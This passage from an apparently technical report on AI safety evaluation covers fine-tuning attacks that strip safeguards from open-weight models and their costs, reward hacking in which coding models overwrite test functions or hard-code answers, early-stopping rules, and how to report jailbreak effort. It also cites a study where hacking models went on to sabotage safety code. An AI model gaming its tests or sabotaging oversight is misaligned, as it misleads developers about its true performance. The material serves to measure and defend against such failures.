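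But the integral can't replace the breaking point, because it mixes how long a safeguard lasts with how capable the model is. For example, a model that scores 0.9 on the general tests throughout the attack, and whose safety falls from 0.75 to 0.4 at step 100, would average 0.42. A weaker model with a capability of 0.5 and a safety that stays at 0.75 would average only 0.38, even though it never lost its safeguard.

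Dahlgren and Muhamed's results also require careful interpretation. TAR came last of 11 models, with a score of 0.145. Its average safety was 0.917, meaning it answered only about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a valid answer. Most of the other models had no special safeguard for biosecurity knowledge, so their scores partly reflect how much of that knowledge they had to begin with.

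Small differences between the scores mean little. A Llama model with one defence scored 0.321, a similar model without it scored 0.316, and a model with another defence scored 0.297. Changing the number of examples per step from 8 to 4 moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, which is more than the gap between it and either defended model. Each test also used only 100 questions, so a single accuracy figure can be off by nearly ten percentage points in either direction. The curves are more useful than the integral, since a reader can choose a threshold and see roughly when each model crossed it. With a check every 100 steps, a failure first seen at step 400 could have happened any time after step 300.

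### Models that never learned the subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its pretraining data. They listed 6,178 terms connected with biological threats and removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of all documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. In a more selective version, a small classifier reviews the flagged documents and keeps the harmless ones. This version adds less than 1% to the training compute.

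The filtered models did about as well on general tests as a model trained on unfiltered data. On a version of the biosecurity test that hides the alternative answers, they scored 24% and 27%, close to guessing, while the unfiltered model scored 36%. The gap is narrow, and even the unfiltered model knew little about the subject, so we can't tell from this experiment how well filtering would work for a model with expert knowledge.

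O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models twice on a set of 24,453 scientific papers about the subject that had been filtered out. They report that the models substantially resisted this attack for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The attack ended there, so 300 million tokens is a lower limit on how much of this kind of training the filtered models can resist.

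Fine-tuning on harmless text gave the clearest sign that the knowledge was missing from the filtered models, not just hidden. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned these models on Wikipedia text, the models' biosecurity scores did not change, but the same training quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. Qi and colleagues found that TAR also failed after training on texts that did not contain the forbidden knowledge.

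Caution is still warranted because O'Brien and colleagues plotted the average of four fine-tuning runs, whereas an attacker would keep the best run. They also warn that other attacks might work better. The history of TAR makes an outside test especially desirable, but Hossain and colleagues' results don't provide one because they cover only safeguards based on refusal.

Filtering also has weaknesses that resistance to fine-tuning can't fix. The filtered models could answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with such passages. Filtering doesn't seem to protect refusals either. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning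 better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply.

### The most a safeguard can achieve

A model whose training data was filtered to exclude a subject gives an upper limit for safeguards that try to remove knowledge of that subject. If a safeguard has erased the knowledge completely, an attacker should need about as much training to restore it as to teach it to a filtered model of the same size. If the attacker needs much less, some of the knowledge was still there. For example, if a safeguard fails after 300 steps and a comparable filtered model withstands at least 10,000 steps of the same attack, the safeguard lasted at most 3% as long as complete removal would have.

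A safeguard could in principle exceed this ceiling by making the model hard to teach. That would probably hinder honest users who want to fine-tune it, and it would add little protection, because the attacker could teach another open model of similar ability instead. If an unprotected open model already has the knowledge, the safeguard does not delay attackers who know about that model.

Tamirisa and colleagues assume a more generous limit. They exclude attackers who could use a significant share of the computing needed for pretraining, since such people could train their own model without safeguards. For O'Brien and colleagues' models, pretraining took about 1,800 times as much computing as the fine-tuning attack. Nobody has tested a wide range of computing budgets between these two amounts, and teaching a model one subject probably takes much less computing than pretraining it. A test of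 1,000 or 5,000 steps covers only the low end of the range.

For refusals, the ceiling is usually much lower. The model already has the knowledge, and many developers also publish the base model, which never learned to refuse, so an attacker can start from that. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 base model reached an average harmfulness of 0.84 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the version with further training. Making that version harder to attack would not help much while the base model remained available. Among the Llama models, the versions with further training were more harmful than the base models, because they gave better answers once they complied.

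### What 10,000 steps cost

Training a model with N weights on L tokens takes about 6NL computing operations, three times as many as running it over the same text, because the training algorithm must also work out how to change the weights. For the attack on the filtered models, this gives

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

O'Brien and colleagues measured about 558 trillion operations per second on each of their Nvidia H100 chips during pretraining. At that speed, one chip would finish the attack in a little over six hours. Their training used 8.32 operations per weight and token instead of 6, mainly because it repeated some calculations to save memory, which raises the estimate to about nine hours. Assuming the chip rents for $3 an hour, the attack would cost about $26.

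The real attacks took about 17 hours on two newer chips, or 34 chip-hours, so the fine-tuning must have run less efficiently than the pretraining. At the same price per chip-hour, they cost about $100. The simple formula gives the right order of magnitude but underestimates the cost by a factor of about four.

The table applies the same nine-hour method to all three tests so that they can be compared. It assumes a model with 8 billion weights in the first two rows.

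| Attack | Steps | Examples | Tokens | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlgren and Muhamed, full run | 500 | 4,000 | up to 8 million | $1 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues, longest attacks | 5,000 | 320,000 | up to 82 million | $8 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 160,000 | 305 million | $26 |

O'Brien and colleagues' attack ran for twice as many steps as the longest attacks on TAR, but it used half as many examples and almost four times as much text, so comparing them by steps alone would be misleading.

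A safeguard that lasts 10,000 fine-tuning steps instead of 100 is a hundred times more tamper-resistant, but it adds only $26 to $100 to the attacker's computing bill. Trying 40 settings at full length would cost $1,000 to $4,000 in total, and an attacker could save most of that by stopping unpromising runs early or using published settings. A model with ten times as many weights would cost about ten times as much to attack.

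O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many. They point out that anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more for very little money. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The biosecurity, chemical and cybersecurity datasets and tests that researchers use in this field cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help, in which case the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the computing.

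That estimate could be too high or too low. The $200,000 includes the cost of writing the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the biology papers in the collection came from a public database. But those papers are a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, which would be harder to find and check. Nobody knows how much of that material a model would need, or how good it would have to be. For a filtered model, the number of suitable documents and the hours of expert work needed to assemble them may therefore measure the delay better than training steps do. However, anyone who obtains a finished collection can skip that work.

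## Reward hacking onset and stopping training early

A developer can stop a reinforcement learning run before reward hacking takes over, but can't stop a fine-tuning attack on published weights. To stop the run in time, the developer has to know roughly when hacking would begin and give up any real progress that later steps would have brought.

### The peak in the true reward

The theory of early stopping comes from work on reward models, the networks that predict which answers people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how the real quality of answers changes as training raises their predicted score. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on its labels.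 They then trained a language model to score well on a small reward model and used the large one to check whether the answers were actually improving.

The answers improved at first and then got worse. To measure how far training had gone, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which expresses how much the trained model's probabilities for its answers differ from those of the starting model. With d for the square root of this divergence, the true reward followed

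R(d) = d × (A − B log d),

where log is the natural logarithm. A sets the early gain, and B sets how fast the reward model's flaws eat into it. The slope of this curve is A − B log d − B, which is zero when log d = A/B − 1. The peak therefore lies at

d = exp(A/B − 1),

and the true reward there is B times that distance.

Suppose A is 1 and B is 0.25. The true reward peaks at a distance of about 20, where it is 5.0. Cutting B to 0.20 moves the peak to about 55 and raises it to 10.9. The true reward still falls after the peak, as it does for any B above zero, and returns to its starting value at 2.7 times the peak's distance. The original run has therefore lost all its gains by a distance of 55, which is where the improved run peaks. Someone who compared the two runs only at that distance would see a complete failure and a complete success, although the improved run would also lose all its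 gains by a distance of 148.

In these experiments, larger reward models had a lower B and about the same A, so they postponed the decline. The distance d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a peak 2.7 times as far away takes about 2.7 times as many steps to reach. Using a larger language model hardly moved the peak.

Collecting fresh judgments and retraining the reward model during the run should also help. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this in k rounds adds B log k inside the formula's brackets. Repeating the derivation with that term puts the peak at k × exp(A/B − 1), so four rounds would postpone the decline fourfold. They did not test this, and they expected the formula to break down if the rounds became too short.

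How far an improvement moves the peak depends on the shape of the curve. When Gao and colleagues studied best-of-n sampling, in which the developer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the true reward followed d × (A − Bd), which peaks at A/(2B). Cutting B from 0.25 to 0.20 there moves the peak only from 2 to 2.5. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, but a quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. A developer can therefore fit the data well and still be far wrong about how much longer an improved run could safely last.

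More data postpones the decline only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, conclude that the KL divergence a developer can usefully allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles that logarithm and therefore the useful KL divergence, but raises its square root d by only 41%. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, so the upper end of this example is an extrapolation.

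### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Finding the peak with Gao and colleagues' formula requires measurements of the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that needs only a limit on how much the proxy reward can differ from the true one.

The analysis covers small decision problems, such as crossing a grid, with a finite number of situations and actions. We can describe a program's behaviour by listing how often it takes each action in each situation, and treat that list as a point in space. Each reward corresponds to a direction, and a behaviour earns more of the reward the further it lies in that direction. Let θ be the largest angle that could separate the proxy's direction from the true reward's.

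Training first moves the behaviour straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward as long as θ is below 90°. But not every point is a possible behaviour. When training reaches the edge of what is possible, it has to turn and move along the edge. If its new direction makes an angle φ with the proxy's, the angle with the true reward's direction could be as large as φ + θ. The true reward is certain to rise only while this sum is below 90°, which is the same as

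cos φ > sin θ.

The developer can measure cos φ without knowing the true reward. It equals the proxy reward gained per unit of movement, divided by the gain per unit from moving straight along the proxy's direction. Training should stop once this ratio falls to 0.5 if θ is 30°, or to 0.17 if θ is 10°.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on 30,400 combinations of problems and rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them without the rule and in none with it. But the rule stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, which reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the type of problem. In most runs this protection was unnecessary, because the true reward would not have fallen without the rule.

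The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than θ, and the outcome can then be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgments of the true reward. For a language model, though, experts can only judge the kinds of answers the model already gives. Until a coding model learns to rewrite the tests, passing the tests and solving the problem look almost the same. The estimated angle would therefore be small, and the rule would let training continue. A language model also faces too many situations for anyone to list its behaviour exactly.

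### When coding models begin to hack

A reward model usually has many small flaws, so the true reward declines gradually, but training on a coding task with one large loophole can fail much more abruptly. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems in which its answer could replace the function that runs the tests. Before training, it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. It learned to hack within about 80 to 100 steps, and after 200 steps about 79% of its answers to separate test problems were hacks.

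Each step used 256 answers, so a rate of 0.09% means one attempt every four or five steps from the start of training. Even if that rate had never risen, the model would have tried the trick about 20 times in the first 90 steps. Most of the delay was probably the time training took to make the trick common after the model had found it.

*SimHack* studies the same loophole on a much larger scale, along with a second one that lets a model pass by hard-coding the answers to the examples shown in the problem. Its dataset of 325 training runs contains more than 19 million answers and took about 9,000 GPU hours to produce. The runs follow 33 recipes, each specifying the starting model, the order of the problems, and settings such as the number of answers per problem and the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights.

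The hacking rate before training was a poor predictor of when a model would reach onset, defined here as a hacking rate of 50%. A model that hacked more often at the start could take longer to get there. The researchers therefore built a simulator of the whole training process. For each problem, it tracks the probability that an answer will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it samples answers to the problems the training recipe calls for, then adjusts the probabilities using effects learned from real runs. A successful hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. Repeating the simulation gives a range of onset steps, much as repeated training runs would.

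In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights and used it to predict when reward hacking would begin in a model with 4 billion weights under eight recipes. They compared its predictions with real runs of those recipes. As a benchmark, they also predicted the onset from five other real runs of the same recipe.

| | Simulator | Five real runs |
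|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and real onsets | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Average loss at the 20th percentile | 7.9% | 8.3% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean the simulator ranked all eight recipes correctly. The ten small runs used about 133 chip-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. The simulator can then screen any number of recipes with almost no extra compute.

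These results are harder to interpret because the researchers recorded the final step as the onset for runs that never hacked, although those runs should count as censored. If more than half of a recipe's runs never hack, its median onset is simply the length of the run. One recipe shows an error of exactly zero for both the simulator and the real runs, probably because none of its runs hacked. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%, still less than half that of the five real runs.

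The 20th percentile matters more than the median to a developer who wants to stop in time, and the simulator predicted it hardly better than five real runs did. The loss in the last row of the table penalises a prediction that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early by the same amount. Three of the eight recipes had losses between 14% and 16%, which means their predictions were either 18% to 20% too late or more than 70% too early. Too late seems much more likely. A developer who relied on such a prediction should plan to stop about a sixth sooner than the predicted time.

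*SimHack* also used the simulator to look for orderings of the training problems that would delay hacking. The researchers designed several by hand, picked the four that looked best in simulation, and tested them in real training. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than with four ordinary orderings, so training stayed safe for almost twice as long. Honest accuracy before onset, the share of answers that were correct without hacking, was only 4.7% higher. That gain is relative, so 40% would become about 42%.

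The comparison group may also make the new orders look better than they are. It included one order that put the most hackable problems first and another that put the easiest first, and the easiest-first order led to hacking sooner than many alternatives. *SimHack* suggests that starting with easy problems leaves the hard ones until late in training, when hacks face little competition from correct answers. Starting with easy problems is common, though, because it can help a model learn.

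### Removing the examples that teach cheating

Early stopping doesn't remove the cause of the hacking. Khalifa and colleagues tried removing one cause in their number game, where the model can edit the program that checks its answer. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model. About 1.2% of these solutions passed the check by cheating.

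One Qwen model with 7 billion weights learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning after this fine-tuning, and eventually cheated in more than 96% of its answers. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating solutions first and repeated the same training, the cheating rate stayed near zero throughout the run. The model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried.

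The amount of data implies a run of roughly 500 steps, about five times as long as the unfiltered model took to start hacking. By the longer-run test described earlier, this rules out a delay of less than about fivefold but not a longer one. The result also comes from a single model, and the loophole was still open. Two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without any of these solutions learned to hack anyway, so filtering could not have prevented this.

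Reducing the number of cheating examples did less than removing them. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were examples of cheating. All three models started hacking earlier when the share was larger. In a Llama model, hacking rose to about 80% with every share, so using fewer cheating examples only delayed it. In the two Qwen models, the smallest share also reduced hacking, at least until training ended. Hacking levelled off at about 19% and 40% with that share, compared with 45% to 52% with the larger ones.

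### The old method, stopped early

A new method that delays failure should do better than the old method stopped at its best point. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed how misleading a comparison without this baseline can be. They studied adversarial training of image classifiers, which attackers can fool by changing an image's pixels very slightly.

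With the standard method, altered test pictures fooled the classifier 43.2% of the time partway through training but 51.4% of the time at the end, because the classifier had fitted its training pictures too closely. A newer method, TRADES, had a reported error of 43.4%, eight percentage points below the standard method's final result, but that figure came from stopping TRADES early. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. TRADES had no advantage over the standard method when both were stopped early.

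Rice and colleagues then tried other remedies on a smaller network. The table gives the share of altered pictures that fooled it.

| Remedy | Error of the final network | Lowest error during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping only | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| Penalty on large weights | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Masking part of each picture | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Blending pairs of pictures | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Extra pictures without human labels | 47.1% | 40.2% |

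When training ran to the end, none of the other remedies beat early stopping. Only the extra pictures clearly improved results when combined with early stopping. For the first row, Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using 1,000 pictures held back from training, and came within 0.2 percentage points of the best result. To choose a stopping point for reward hacking in the same way, developers need a measure of honest performance that the model has not learned to exploit.

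### What a threefold delay is worth

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. Most of these answers are bad. One well-known reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the question, and another to answers without punctuation. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such answers to the training data as examples of what to reject, and train a new reward model. After two rounds, their attack no longer finds bad answers that score well.

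With an ordinary reward model, training reached its best result after about 50 steps in a test with a simulated true reward, and after about 80 steps with real preference data. With the new reward model from Bukharin and colleagues, training could continue two to three times as long before reward hacking set in. They note that earlier work, which combined the scores of several reward models, had slowed hacking without preventing it, and their own results don't show that they have prevented it either.

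The new reward models seem to help less when training stops at the best point. In the test with a simulated true reward, they raised peak performance only slightly, and the whole procedure took three times as much computing. A developer who can tell when performance peaks could stop the ordinary run there and get nearly the same performance with a third of the computing. The new reward models are more valuable to a developer who can't locate the peak, because they reduce the damage from stopping late.

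A measure can delay hacking without any benefit. If it makes the model learn everything k times more slowly, including how to hack, onset comes k times later, but the model has learned the same amount of honest work by onset as it would have without the measure. Cutting the learning rate can have roughly this effect. In *SimHack*, the recipe that probably never reached onset had less than half the learning rate of the other seven.

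Some measures also delay hacking by damaging the model. Khalifa and colleagues added a strict warning to each prompt against changing the tests. Hacking fell quickly, but honest success dropped to zero. A penalty for detected hacks reduced hacking more slowly and let honest success recover and keep improving. The strict warning would have looked better than the penalty if judged only by the hacking rate.

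In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict weight changes to directions taken from clean training. They report that this delays hacking on mathematical problems and better preserves performance on the task. The second result matters more, because the restriction could have delayed hacking just by slowing the model's learning.

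### A procedure for stopping

These results suggest the following procedure for a developer who can't be sure of having closed every loophole.

1. Choose the hacking rate that counts as a failure, and estimate the range of onset steps from repeated small runs or a simulator. Treat runs that never hack as censored.
2. Plan to stop at a low percentile of that range, with a margin for errors in the prediction.
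3. Save the weights often during the run, and measure hacking and honest performance each time. Keep the hacking detector out of the reward.
4. If hacking rises early, stop and return to weights saved before the rise began. Repair the flaw before continuing.
5. Compare this run with other methods by honest performance at each method's own stopping point, and report the computing that each one used.

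The right percentile depends on how much harm a failed run does. If training stops at the 20th percentile, one run in five will already have started hacking. Over five training runs, the chance of at least one such failure is 67%. This may be acceptable if the developer can detect the hacking and go back to earlier weights, because the main loss is then the compute used since those weights were saved. If the developer might miss the hacking, the percentile has to be much lower, and estimating it takes many more runs. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs fail before a given step takes 59 runs without a failure. At about 49 chip-hours per run, as in *SimHack*, those runs would take nearly 2,900 chip-hours for one recipe with a small model.

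The planned stopping point also determines when the learning rate drops. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, the classifier became most robust shortly after the first drop. A run planned for 400 steps but cut off at step 150 may miss this benefit. Planning the whole schedule around the earlier end is better, but this can also change when reward hacking begins, so the developer has to predict the onset again.

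A warning signal can help during the run. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* measures how far a model has internalised the flawed reward. On average, this measure crossed its threshold near step 124, about 40 steps before the hacking rate reached a sustained 25%. It also helped predict future hacking among models with the same current hacking rate. But a single new run may give less warning, because the 40-step lead comes from curves averaged over several runs, and the researchers chose the threshold to describe those curves.

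Going back a few steps is often not enough. In the earlier example with a logistic curve, hacking passed 2% at step 49 and 50% at step 80. A developer who noticed hacking at step 80 would have to go back more than 30 steps to reach weights from before it passed 2%. If training then continued with the same loophole, hacking would probably return within a few dozen steps, because the saved model would already have learned some of the habit.

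### Hacks that nobody detects

The procedure relies on detecting hacks, and *SimHack* claims only to predict detectable hacking. Even for detectable hacks, the measured onset depends on how a hack is defined. For the hard-coding loophole, *SimHack* counted an answer as a hack only if it passed all the visible examples and none of the hidden tests. An answer that hard-coded the examples and passed one hidden test by luck would not count. This rule avoids mistaking honest errors for hacks, but it can make the onset look later than it is.

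Unlike penalising detected hacks, early stopping does not reward the model for hiding its hacks from the detector. But developers who try hundreds of training recipes and keep the one with the latest detected onset may accidentally select a recipe whose hacks the detector tends to miss. They can check for this with a second detector that they did not use to choose the recipe.

Checks after training may not find the problem either. In an alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests for these behaviours, but says the most concerning ones are still difficult to find before release. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that training was stopped in time.

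### Harm before the onset

Hacking can do damage well before half of a run's answers are hacks. In the logistic example, with 256 answers per step, the model has already hacked about 1,400 times when it reaches the 50% onset at step 80. Stopping at step 60 would reduce this to about 160.

Whether these early hacks matter depends on what else the model learns from them. Khalifa and colleagues describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which Claude models that learned to hack coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings. If such effects can begin while hacking is still rare, stopping just before the 50% onset is too late. *SimHack*'s simulator produces the whole hacking curve, so it could also predict when hacking will pass 1% or 2%, but *SimHack* tests the simulator's accuracy only at 50%.

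It is also hard to measure how much harm a given amount of hacking causes. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested a proposed remedy as part of a follow-up to the MacDiarmid study, but misalignment was rare and the margins of error were wide, which made it difficult to draw conclusions from that test. Until better measurements exist, a developer worried about these wider effects should test the saved weights for misalignment as well as hacking.

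### Variation between runs

An average over several runs can describe none of them accurately. When Wong and colleagues tried several ways to suppress hacking, most runs either stayed almost clean or jumped to a hacking rate of 40% to 60%. If two runs out of ten reach 50% and the others stay at zero, the average is 10%, which suggests a mild problem in every run instead of a severe one in two. Developers should plot each run separately and report how many failed.

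Models also start exploiting different flaws at different points in training. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, models tended to exploit a bonus for a certain tone or choice of words early in training, and a bonus for praising their own answers later. A stopping point based on one known flaw therefore doesn't protect against another, perhaps unlisted, flaw that the model exploits sooner.

A developer may be able to afford only one full run of the largest models, so the range of onsets has to come from smaller ones. *SimHack* made predictions for a model about seven times as large as the one it learned from, with the same problems and loophole. A developer making predictions for a model a hundred times as large, trained on many kinds of tasks, has much less reason to trust them. In that case, measurements made during the run are more useful than the prediction made before it.

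### Pressure to train longer

Early stopping also requires a developer to end a run that still seems to be going well. The training score usually keeps rising after hacking begins, and honest performance may still be rising at the planned stopping point. A developer under commercial pressure can easily find reasons to continue for another hundred steps. This would be harder if the developer set the stopping point before the run and needed approval from someone outside the training team for any extension.

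Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that developers have moved from reward models towards rewards that a program can check, which sustain much longer training. Their method aims to allow longer training with reward models too. During the run, a language model looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage and writes penalties for them. In tests on clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and produced better results.

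Unlike a method that only slows learning, this one improved performance on outside measures. But a developer who responds by extending every run loses the safety margin that the delay added. If a measure moves the onset from step 200 to step 400 and the developer moves the end of training from step 150 to step 390, the margin shrinks from 50 steps to 10, and the run is less safe than it was without the measure.

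Early stopping works best when the model learns most of what the developer wants well before hacking begins. If a run is planned for thousands of steps and hacking is expected to begin at step 100, stopping before then would give up nearly all of the training. In that case, the developer has a much stronger reason to spend money on closing the loophole or removing the examples that teach cheating, and to keep early stopping for the flaws that remain.

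## Reporting a delay

Most readers of a safety result see one sentence with one number, such as "reward hacking begins at step 300". They can't judge that result without knowing how many runs the developer made, when those runs ended and what counted as hacking. A safe's rating gives the attack tools and the working time in a few characters, but a report on an AI safeguard needs about a page because attackers and training runs vary more than drills do.

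### What to state

| Item | What the reader needs |
|---|---|
| Failure event | The exact occurrence that stops the clock, who or what detects it, and how often the detector is wrong |
| Clock | The unit, what counts towards it, and the settings needed to convert it |
| Attacker's skill | Experience with similar models, and the reward for succeeding |
| Tools and access | Software, other models, and what the attacker could see of the safeguards |
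| Independent trials | The number of separate trials, with several wordings of one request grouped as one |
| Horizon | The point at which unfailed trials ended, and whether the tester chose it beforehand |
| Censored trials | How many there were, and why each one ended |
| Survival curve | The whole curve with 95% intervals, with the measure and without it |
| Percentiles | The 10th beside the median, or a lower limit if the curve never falls that far |
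| Strongest attack | The attack that worked soonest, who ran it, and whether they work for the developer |
| Cost in usefulness | Harmless requests refused, honest performance lost, or computing added |
| Competing event | What should end the exposure, how soon, and the evidence that it will |
| Retest date | When the figure expires, and what would make it expire sooner |

Access includes the feedback testers get. Clymer and colleagues describe three ways to grade red-teamers, the people who attack a model to test it. The developer can penalise every wrong submission, allow free resubmission every few minutes, or tell testers in advance what the right answer contains. The same safeguard should appear to last longest under the first method and shortest under the last. Clymer and colleagues also advise against using testers who own shares in the developer, since they gain if the attack fails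 and the product launches.

The retest date can come from a short calculation. Suppose the measured delay is m times as long as it needs to be, and the effort an attack takes halves every h months. The margin is then gone after

h × log₂ m months.

If a provider needs a jailbreak to take at least 24 hours of expert effort, has measured 100 hours, and expects the effort to halve every six months, the measurement is valid for about a year. If it has measured only 30 hours, the measurement is valid for about two months. Nobody has a reliable value for the halving time, h, for expert jailbreaking, so it makes sense to assume a short one. A change to the model or its safeguards, or a newly published attack, should end the validity period immediately.

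### Ten training runs, reported two ways

Suppose a developer tests a measure against reward hacking in ten training runs of 400 steps. All ten runs use the same learning rate and sample 256 answers per step. A run fails at the first step where half of its sampled answers are reward hacks. Six runs fail, at steps 150, 180, 210, 260, 300 and 380, and four reach step 400 without failing.

| Step | Runs that have not failed | 95% interval for the true share |
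|---|---|---|
| 150 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 180 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 210 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 260 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 300 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| 380 | 40% | 17% to 69% |

These are Wilson intervals, a standard choice for shares in small samples, and they are valid here because no run ended early. They are wide, which matters to someone planning to stop at step 200. Eight runs out of ten lasted that long, but the true share could be as low as 49%.

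The median time to failure is step 300. Its 95% interval runs from the second-shortest time, step 180, to the second-longest, which is somewhere beyond step 400. The 10th percentile is step 150 and depends on a single run.

The developer could summarise these results in either of two ways.

| Misleading | Sound |
|---|---|
| "Our method prevents reward hacking in 40% of runs and delays it to step 247 on average in the rest." | "In ten runs of 400 steps (256 answers per step, same learning rate), hacking reached half of sampled answers in six, first at step 150 and with a median of step 300. Four runs (40%, 95% interval 17% to 69%) had not reached it at step 400, and we did not train them further." |

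The data do not support the word "prevents". The last failure came only 20 steps before the end, so the curve never levels off. The gap rule described earlier, which tests whether a failure-free period at the end could be due to chance, gives 35% here, far above the usual 5% limit.

The figure of 247 is the mean of the six failures alone, so it depends heavily on when the developer stopped the runs. If every run had ended at step 250, only the first three failures would have counted and the mean would have been 180. Counting each of the four surviving runs as 400 steps gives a mean of 308 up to step 400, which is a fair summary as long as the 400-step horizon is reported with it.

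In this case the wrong mean makes the measure look worse than it is, so nobody would choose it to deceive. A spreadsheet calculates it by default when the cells for the unfinished runs are blank. But it can hide a real effect. If ten runs without the measure had all failed, at step 240 on average, comparing 240 with 247 would suggest that the measure did nothing, although four runs with it lasted past step 400. The sound sentence therefore still needs to be accompanied by the results without the measure and the honest performance of both groups.

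### Wordings to avoid

| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| "The safeguard prevents jailbreaks." | "No attack succeeded within 100 attempts on any of 200 requests. We did not test further." |
| "The new model is 12 times harder to break." | "One attack took 1 hour on the old model and one took 12 hours on the new model. Two trials are too few for a ratio." |
| "Testers found no failures." | "Four testers spent 60 hours in total, none more than 20, and none succeeded." |
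| "The method delays hacking by 200 steps." | "The method delays hacking by 200 steps, with 256 answers per step and the same learning rate in both groups." |

The last correction matters because a lower learning rate can postpone onset by itself. With the third, a reader can judge how much preparation the test allowed for and apply the rule for tests without failures, which gives a mean time to failure of at least 20 hours if the hazard is constant.

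Qualifications tend to get dropped when one writer repeats another's result. The UK AI Security Institute described its 40-fold figure as a difference in expert effort between two models, for certain kinds of request. The UK government announced it as an improvement "between model generations". A press report may keep only the number. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the Institute's testers got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot "in about six hours". That could mean six hours for one person or for a whole team, and the result could be one useful tip or a jailbreak that works every time. Developers can make such details harder to cut by putting the number of trials and the kind of request in the same sentence as the time.

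### What existing guidance asks for

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps for developers. They should state what the safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the attackers they have in mind, and list the safeguards they plan to use. They should then gather evidence, which AISI wants third parties to collect or check, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. These steps cover several items on the checklist, including the attacker, outside testing and the need to retest. But AISI's summary of the steps sets no unit for effort, so a developer could follow it with a pass/fail test at a single level of effort.

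*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of what a model knows about chemistry and biology, comes closer to requiring developers to report a time. Jailbreaks matter in these tests because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. At minimum, developers must either disclose whether they tried to bypass the safeguards or show results from a version without them. For full compliance, they must also describe how rigorous their attempts were, for example by stating how much time they spent looking for jailbreaks. That figure gives the length of the search, but not when or how often it succeeded.

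Even developers who documented a lot left out useful details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against this standard, and found that each contained useful details missing from the others.

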